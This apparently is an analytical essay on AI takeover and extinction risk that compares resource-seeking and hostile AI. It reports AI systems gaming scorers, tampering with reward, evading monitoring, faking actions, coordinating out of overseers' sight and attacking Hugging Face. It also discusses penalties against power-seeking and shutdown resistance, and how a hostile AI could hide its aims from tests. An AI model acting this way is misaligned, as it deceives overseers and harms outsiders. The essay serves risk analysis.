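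An AI's slight concern for people protects them much less from being killed as a threat than from being killed for resources. While people can still launch missiles or build a rival AI, an AI that spares them could lose its whole future. If they reduced its chance of success by only one in a thousand, its expected loss would be a million times greater than if it gave up a billionth of its resources. Soares argues that killing people would also be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that an AI that had already won could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using a trivial share of its resources. That seems right, but it would protect only people who survived the takeover.

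### Survival in a shelter

Even if slight concern kept people alive, they might not live well. Greenblatt points out that a slightly concerned AI could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived in a shelter. He expects that preserving the Earth would also take few resources, but it would take more than preserving people, and an AI might be willing to give up only enough to keep people alive.

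The Guam kingfisher survived in a similar way. People accidentally brought the brown tree snake to Guam, and it ate most of the island's forest birds. In the 1980s, biologists caught the last wild kingfishers and bred them in zoos, where the whole species lived for more than thirty years. Ecologists do not count it as extinct, although it had lost its entire habitat and could not have lasted without its keepers.

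People in a shelter would depend on the AI for air, food and every decision about their future. They might live comfortably, since an AI with a whole solar system to use could give them a lot of space. But an AI that aimed only for human survival would not have to make them comfortable, and it might not save everyone, because a few thousand people would be enough to preserve the species.

An AI could also upload people, scanning their brains, letting their bodies die and running the copies in a pleasant simulation. Greenblatt counts this as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it after reflection. Many people would refuse on religious grounds or because they do not believe a copy would be them. Storing the scans without ever running them would be no different from death.

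### Limits that developers could build in

Developers might build an AI whose goals require few resources, so that they don't have to rely on its kindness. An AI that could fully meet its goals with a few gigawatts of power would have no reason to cover the Earth with machines.

Yudkowsky doubts that developers would settle for this. In MIRI's essay, he says that if OpenAI built an AI that retired to the woods with one small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that solves hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. His example of persistence is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into software and retrieve a secret text. A fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model found a control system the testers had left open by mistake and used it to start a new copy of the software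 that printed the text.

The incident shows that training can make an AI very persistent, but not that it makes an AI seek unlimited resources. The model was trying to get one piece of text, and once it had the text, it had no further use for the test computers. A persistent AI with a modest goal might do a great deal to achieve it and then stop.

Yudkowsky's second objection is harder to answer. An AI with modest aims might build a more ambitious AI to do its work. Modest aims allow this without requiring it, because building the other AI would satisfy them just as well.

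Developers could instead penalize an AI for gaining power. The best-known method is attainable utility preservation, which the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues developed. They give the AI a set of extra goals that it is not supposed to pursue, and use them to measure how much it could achieve if it tried. The AI then chooses the action with the highest score:

score = R − λ × D

- R is the reward for the task itself.
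- D is the average change in how well the AI could achieve the extra goals, compared with doing nothing. Gains and losses both count as positive changes.
- λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an AI's task is to make paperclips, and its extra goals are to pump water, build bridges and calculate digits of pi. Buying some wire barely affects how well it could do these other things. Seizing a power station would help with all of them, so the penalty is large even though the developers never mentioned power stations. With invented figures, the scores are:

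| Action | R | D | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy wire and make some paperclips | 10 | 0.5 | 9.95 | 9.5 | −2.5 |
| Seize a power station and make many | 30 | 30 | 27 | 0 | −720 |

With a weight of 1, the AI buys the wire. The method also discourages it from resisting shutdown. If people are about to switch it off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything. Blocking the shutdown would greatly increase its abilities compared with doing nothing, and so would bring a large penalty.

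Developers could try to counter instrumental convergence, the tendency of AIs with different goals to seek power, by penalizing an AI for changes in its ability to achieve a set of extra goals. Because power helps with almost any goal, this ability changes when the AI gains power, so developers can detect the gain without listing every way to get power. In small simulated worlds, Turner and colleagues found that agents with this penalty completed their tasks with less collateral damage, even when the researchers chose the extra goals at random.

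The table also shows that the weight can be too low or too high. At 0.1 the AI seizes the power station, and at 25 it does nothing. Developers could start with a high weight and lower it until the AI became useful, but a weight that was safe for a weak AI might be far too low for one that could gain much more by seizing power.

Small gains can also add up. Each purchase of wire scores 9.5, so the AI will keep buying as long as the score stays positive. If every purchase adds 0.5 to its abilities, a thousand purchases add 500, far more than the power station would have. The penalty discourages each gain in power but doesn't limit the total. A resource-seeking AI that expanded slowly through such purchases could eventually need as much land as one that took it by force.

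Some harm would bring no penalty because it does not affect what the AI can do. If the AI poisoned a river it never used, it could kill people in a town downstream and remain just as able to pump water elsewhere, build bridges and calculate pi. An extra goal of keeping that river clean would help, but the developers would have to think of it in advance.

The AI could also build a helper without any penalty. If the helper made only paperclips and ignored all other orders, it would not make the first AI any better at pumping water or building bridges, so the penalty could stay near zero while the helper took over the world's steel industry. To forbid helpers, developers would need a definition that covered every program, company or person the AI might set to work for it.

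All these calculations assume the AI tries to maximize the score. A misaligned AI might not, since the penalty is part of what its developers intended. Training might produce an AI that avoids gaining power only in situations like those in its tests, where seizing a power station was never possible.

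## How a directly hostile AI compares

Most of the reasons a resource-seeking AI might spare people would not restrain an AI whose goal is to kill them. A hostile AI would try to kill people even if keeping them alive used few resources. Its need for human labour would protect people only until it could do without that labour. Given the same power, an AI that sought to kill everyone would therefore be deadlier than one that sought land and energy. Introduced predators are the natural comparison for a hostile AI, but they differ from it in ways that affect how many people might survive.

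### Why a predator is an imperfect model

A predator lives on its prey, so it suffers if it kills too many. Lotka and Volterra, whose equations describe competition, also wrote a pair for predators and prey:

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

- N is the number of prey and P the number of predators.
- r is the rate, per head, at which the prey increase when nothing hunts them.
- a is the fraction of the prey that each predator catches in a given time.
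- e is the number of new predators that each catch supports.
- m is the predators' death rate.

The predators increase only while N is greater than m/(ea). As an invented example, suppose half of the predators die each year, each one catches 1% of the prey, and ten catches support one new predator. With fewer than 500 prey, the predators die faster than they breed, and the prey may recover.

Cats and rats escape this limit by eating other animals too. A hostile AI would escape it completely, because its machines would run on electricity and P would not fall as people died. If the machines killed half of the remaining people every month, the population would fall from 8 billion to 800 million in a little over three months, to a few thousand in about 21 months, and to one person in about 33. The first nine-tenths of the deaths would take only a tenth of the time, even if survivors never became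 harder to find. An AI could therefore be able to kill most people but still be far from able to kill everyone.

Campaigns to eradicate animals are probably a closer model for a hostile AI than predation, because the people who run them want the animals gone. On Santiago, in the Galápagos, conservationists set out to remove tens of thousands of feral goats that were destroying the native plants. The last goats hid, so the hunters released others with radio collars, which joined the survivors and led the hunters to them. By 2006 none were left. On the North American mainland, hunters and trappers have killed millions of coyotes, yet coyotes now live across more of the continent than they did two centuries ago.

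People are as widespread and adaptable as coyotes, but they seek company as the goats did, which would make them easier to find. A hostile AI that controlled the telephone networks could track them without collars. It could also keep searching for as long as its machines worked, whereas eradication campaigns run by people tend to run out of money.

### RAND's study of deliberate extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) examined whether an AI could complete such a campaign in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report for RAND, an American research institute. Michael Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove this wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would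 try, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

Vermeer and his colleagues considered three ways an AI could try to cause human extinction. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if the AI launched every warhead in the world, because people are too numerous and spread out. They found engineered diseases a plausible route to extinction, but the AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because some people could move towards the poles, but an AI that deliberately released much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave them nowhere to go.

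In each case, the difficulty is reaching the last survivors. *Extinction of the human species* likewise notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children.

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
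2. It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. It would have to keep running after society collapsed, because killing the survivors would take further action.

Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". If that were true of every route to extinction, the comforting argument about competitors would be largely right, at least on the strictest measure of harm. A resource-seeking AI might cause terrible losses, but only an AI that set out to kill everyone, either as an end in itself or for some other purpose, would cause human extinction.

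In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, disputes RAND's conclusion. It points out that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argues that an AI would not have to kill many people to gain control. In 1940, the Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI in control could then exterminate people by any means and at any pace.

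The Dutch surrendered because they expected most of their people to live. A population that knew its enemy wanted everyone dead would have little reason to stop fighting, so a hostile AI would have to hide its aim until people could no longer resist. An AI that only wanted resources could conquer them while telling the truth about its goals.

A commenter on the reply complained that it gave no example of a fourth method. Unchecked industrial expansion is one, and RAND did not examine it. If the claim about accidents is meant to cover AI in general, such expansion also contradicts it, because waste heat and the loss of farmland could kill people without any plan to kill them. An AI would still need the second and fourth items on RAND's list, control of physical systems and the ability to run without people. But both capabilities would help with almost any large project, so an AI might acquire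 them without thinking about extinction.

RAND's study is therefore good evidence that deliberate extermination is difficult, but it does little to show that extermination requires intent. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report also found that AI could still cause considerable devastation short of extinction if somebody programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

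### Whether training could produce hostility

Developers might create a hostile AI without meaning to. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, because broad bad behaviour emerges from training on one narrow task.

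*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. These figures cover misaligned answers of every kind, so calls to eradicate humanity must have been rarer. When Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seemed to be learning something about the intentions behind the code.

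Domingues and colleagues measured hostility to people separately. They trained eight models on each of 13 sets of bad examples, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice, and tested them on prompts about other subjects. One of their eight measures was "anti-human sentiment". Their score for each measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before the extra training and r′ the rate afterwards. A score of 0.25 means that a model that had never expressed hostility to people now did so in a quarter of its coherent answers.

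In six of the models, anti-human sentiment rose by 0.24 to 0.46 on average. The same training on good examples had almost no effect, so the prompts alone did not produce the hostility. Of the two newest models, one showed a rise of only 0.07 and the other showed none. Newer models may resist the effect, although the model with no rise may have shown none because the training method changed less of it than of the others. Deception rose more than anti-human sentiment in all eight models. These results suggest that if careless training gives an AI a bad character, the AI is more likely to become deceptive than hostile to humanity.

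Nadaf's experiments help explain where the bad character comes from. He showed a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers twice, introducing the speaker once as dangerously reckless and once as careful. Comparing the model's internal activity in the two cases revealed a pattern that represented the reckless character, even before any bad training. When Nadaf blocked this pattern during training on bad examples, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When he added it to the model without this training, they rose to as much as 45.4%. The bad training apparently strengthened a character that the model could already represent.

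The result comes from one model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The character was reckless, which is not the same as wanting people dead. But language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about murderous machines, so they can presumably represent a hostile character too. This somewhat supports Greenblatt's suggestion that an AI could accidentally come to want to harm people.

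A model that writes a few hostile sentences may have no lasting hostile goal. Killing people on a large scale would take an agent that pursued the same aim through thousands of steps, and emergent misalignment experiments rarely test for that. However, an agent with real tools that kept playing a murderous character could do as much damage as one that truly wanted people dead.

### What misbehaving agents have wanted so far

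In longer tasks, the clearest cases of dangerous behaviour have come from AI systems pursuing goals other than harm. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. It did these things to get reward, and it behaved well in tests where nothing was obviously grading it.

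The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved similarly outside a simulation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many of them had received impossible tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a secret text from a program by exploiting one particular flaw, but in many of the programs that flaw did not lead to the text. The agents found a way to work out the text without using the flaw. They then wrongly concluded that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the text, and looked for information that would help them fool it.

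METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Many had more than one motive:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Answers or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could reach | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
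| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of them acted mainly to get information about the scorer. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the motives do not include a wish to hurt Hugging Face or its users. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the rest. They also recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. The agents harmed an outsider because it had something they thought they could use, which is close to what the argument about resource-seeking AI predicts.

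The incident shows that an AI can attack people's property on a large scale without any hostility. It is weaker evidence of what such agents would do if killing people were useful to them, and METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) judges that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full takeover. She imagines agents that keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruit each new model, and gradually gain control of the company's work. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems. The comparison is her personal judgement, and nobody can measure the distance. But every step in her scenario could come from agents trying to keep operating and succeed at their tasks. If she is right about the danger, that is a stronger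 reason to expect a takeover by a resource-seeking AI than by a hostile one.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In the notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part in METR's investigation, estimates how much each cause of death would matter if misaligned AI took over:

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies | Share of people killed, on average |
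|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| An active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not killed everyone | no figure | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | no figure | 25% | 50% |

The causes overlap, so the rows do not simply add up. Greenblatt reaches the last figure by combining the 25% chance of extinction with the other 75% of cases, in which he expects about 35% of people to die. Those cases add roughly another 25 percentage points.

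If we sort AIs by their goals, deaths in the takeover belong with the resource-seeking AI because they are mostly strategic killings. An active wish to kill then contributes 4 of about 23 percentage points of extinction risk, or roughly a sixth. Counting every strategic killing as hostility would raise that contribution to only about 8 points, against 15 for expansion. Greenblatt later raised his estimates for expansion to about a 35% chance that most people die and a 25% chance of extinction, which would reduce the hostile share of extinction risk to about an eighth.

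He thinks an AI is unlikely to have a lasting wish to kill, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably stop caring so much about the fate of the particular people now alive.

Other readers dispute the estimate of deaths from the takeover itself. One commenter called killing people to secure a takeover the most plausible path to extinction by far. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill few people and that an AI could often build up power gradually, without provoking a response. His critics answered that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule, which an AI might not. The objection is a good one, but if it is right, AIs with other goals would kill more people, and hostile AIs would account for an even smaller share of the deaths.

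All these figures are one person's guesses. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and another commenter doubted that anyone knows enough to put numbers on such events. Greenblatt also excludes AI systems that some group of humans controls, so the table does not cover a murderous group with an obedient AI. RAND's study is more relevant to that danger because it examines what an AI could do regardless of who gave it the goal.

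### What would reverse the ranking

Greenblatt estimates each cause's share of the total risk. To compare how deadly the two kinds of AI are, we would also need to know what share of takeovers hostile AI would carry out, which he doesn't estimate. That share must be at least 8%, because he gives an 8% chance that a wish to kill leads to many deaths.

Suppose it is exactly 8%. A hostile takeover would then have a 50% chance of ending in extinction (4/8), and any other takeover about a 21% chance (19/92). The hostile AI would be more than twice as deadly and would still account for much less of the risk. The table starts from these figures and changes them:

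| Takeovers by hostile AI | Chance that a hostile AI kills everyone | Chance that a resource-seeking AI kills everyone | Extinction risk from hostile AI | Extinction risk from resource-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50% | 21% | 4% | 19% |
| 8% | 100% | 21% | 8% | 19% |
| 20% | 100% | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| 35% | 50% | 21% | 18% | 14% |
| 8% | 50% | 3% | 4% | 3% |

Assuming that hostile AI is more lethal is not enough to reverse the ranking. Even if it always killed everyone after taking over, it would have to account for more than about 17% of takeovers to become the larger source of risk. With the original 50% chance of killing everyone, it would have to account for about 30%. The evidence from training doesn't suggest shares that high, but it is too thin to rule them out.

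The last row shows what seems the more likely way for hostile AI to become the main danger. If resource-seeking AIs almost always cared enough about people to keep them alive, and could gain power without mass killing, the chance of one exterminating humanity might fall to 3%. Hostile AI, though rare, would then account for most of the remaining extinction risk. The ranking therefore depends more on how reliably resource-seeking AIs would spare people than on how dangerous a hostile AI would be.

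The ranking on deadliness would reverse if hostile AIs carried out 20% of takeovers and Greenblatt's 4% stayed the same. Each hostile AI would then have a 20% chance of killing everyone, slightly less than a resource-seeking AI. That would make sense if many hostile AIs wanted to hurt people without wanting them all dead.

### Outcomes worse than death

An AI that wanted people to suffer would have a reason to keep them alive. Greenblatt mentions possible outcomes that people would consider as bad as death or worse, and he counts some of them as deaths, such as an AI rewiring people's brains without their consent so that they approve of it. But a death count doesn't distinguish a quick death from decades of torment. If an AI could keep its victims alive indefinitely, or copy their minds, the suffering could exceed anything in human history.

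A small chance of a cruel AI could dominate the comparison for someone who gives extreme suffering enough weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of takeovers led to such suffering for everyone alive and that we counted it as 30 times as bad as being killed. Those cases would then weigh as much as all the deaths Greenblatt expects from industrial expansion, which average 30% of humanity.

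Cruelty does not require hostility, however. Egg producers have kept billions of hens in cages too small to spread their wings in, to make eggs cheaper. A resource-seeking AI that found some use for human bodies or minds might treat people the same way. In Greenblatt's example, an AI might threaten to torture people unless another powerful being that cared about them, such as an alien civilization, gave it what it wanted, and might carry out the threat if refused.

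A hostile AI seems much more likely than a resource-seeking one to produce the worst outcomes. A resource-seeking AI would torment people only if it gained something from it, and it could probably replace human bodies with machines that did the same work better. It would also have no reason to make people suffer more than its purpose required.

### Which threat people would notice first

The invasion record does not show whether people would be as naive as the island birds that did not recognize a cat as dangerous, but people would probably recognize open hostility. If machines began killing people, almost everyone would understand the danger at once, and governments might agree to fight even if they could agree on nothing else about AI.

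Simple hostility may also be easier to detect in tests, especially when a model says it wants to wipe out humanity. Many studies of emergent misalignment ask the eight questions that Betley's team selected and count the bad answers. Domingues and colleagues found that this count could account for 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment, but only 28% of the variation in deception. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions while showing more discrimination on other tests.

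A capable hostile AI would have good reason not to give that warning because, as Thorstad notes, telling people its plans would hardly help it disempower humanity. A disease or a coup prepared in secret could leave people no time to respond. RAND's list suggests that people might still notice the preparations, because the AI would have to gain control of weapons or factories and recruit human helpers. Any helper could reveal the plan, though an AI that needed no helpers would avoid that risk.

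Testing has also missed kinds of misalignment less extreme than an intent to kill. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests that resemble the incidents, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. But Anthropic still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before releasing a model.

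The July agents were comparatively easy to catch because they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people. Even so, about 7% of the records METR examined showed an agent faking some of its actions, appearing to run one command while it ran another. Cotra warns that agents that set out to fool human investigators could hide much better, so the next case may not give such a clear warning. Her concern applies to both kinds of AI, since an agent that only wanted more computing power would have as much reason to hide a theft as a hostile agent would to hide an attack.

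Slow competition would involve no such secret, since anyone could count the data centres, measure the farmland and compare rents with wages. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts a quick "rogue AI" event with this slower route and thinks AI could well lead to human extinction by either route. The slower one would leave more time to respond, but many people would profit from each step.

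People can also notice a problem and still fail to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of a software store at OpenAI caused an outage, and the company began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, worked on the flaw that had given agents control of the store, and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next evening, agents had found another way to leave each other messages, and three days later hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.
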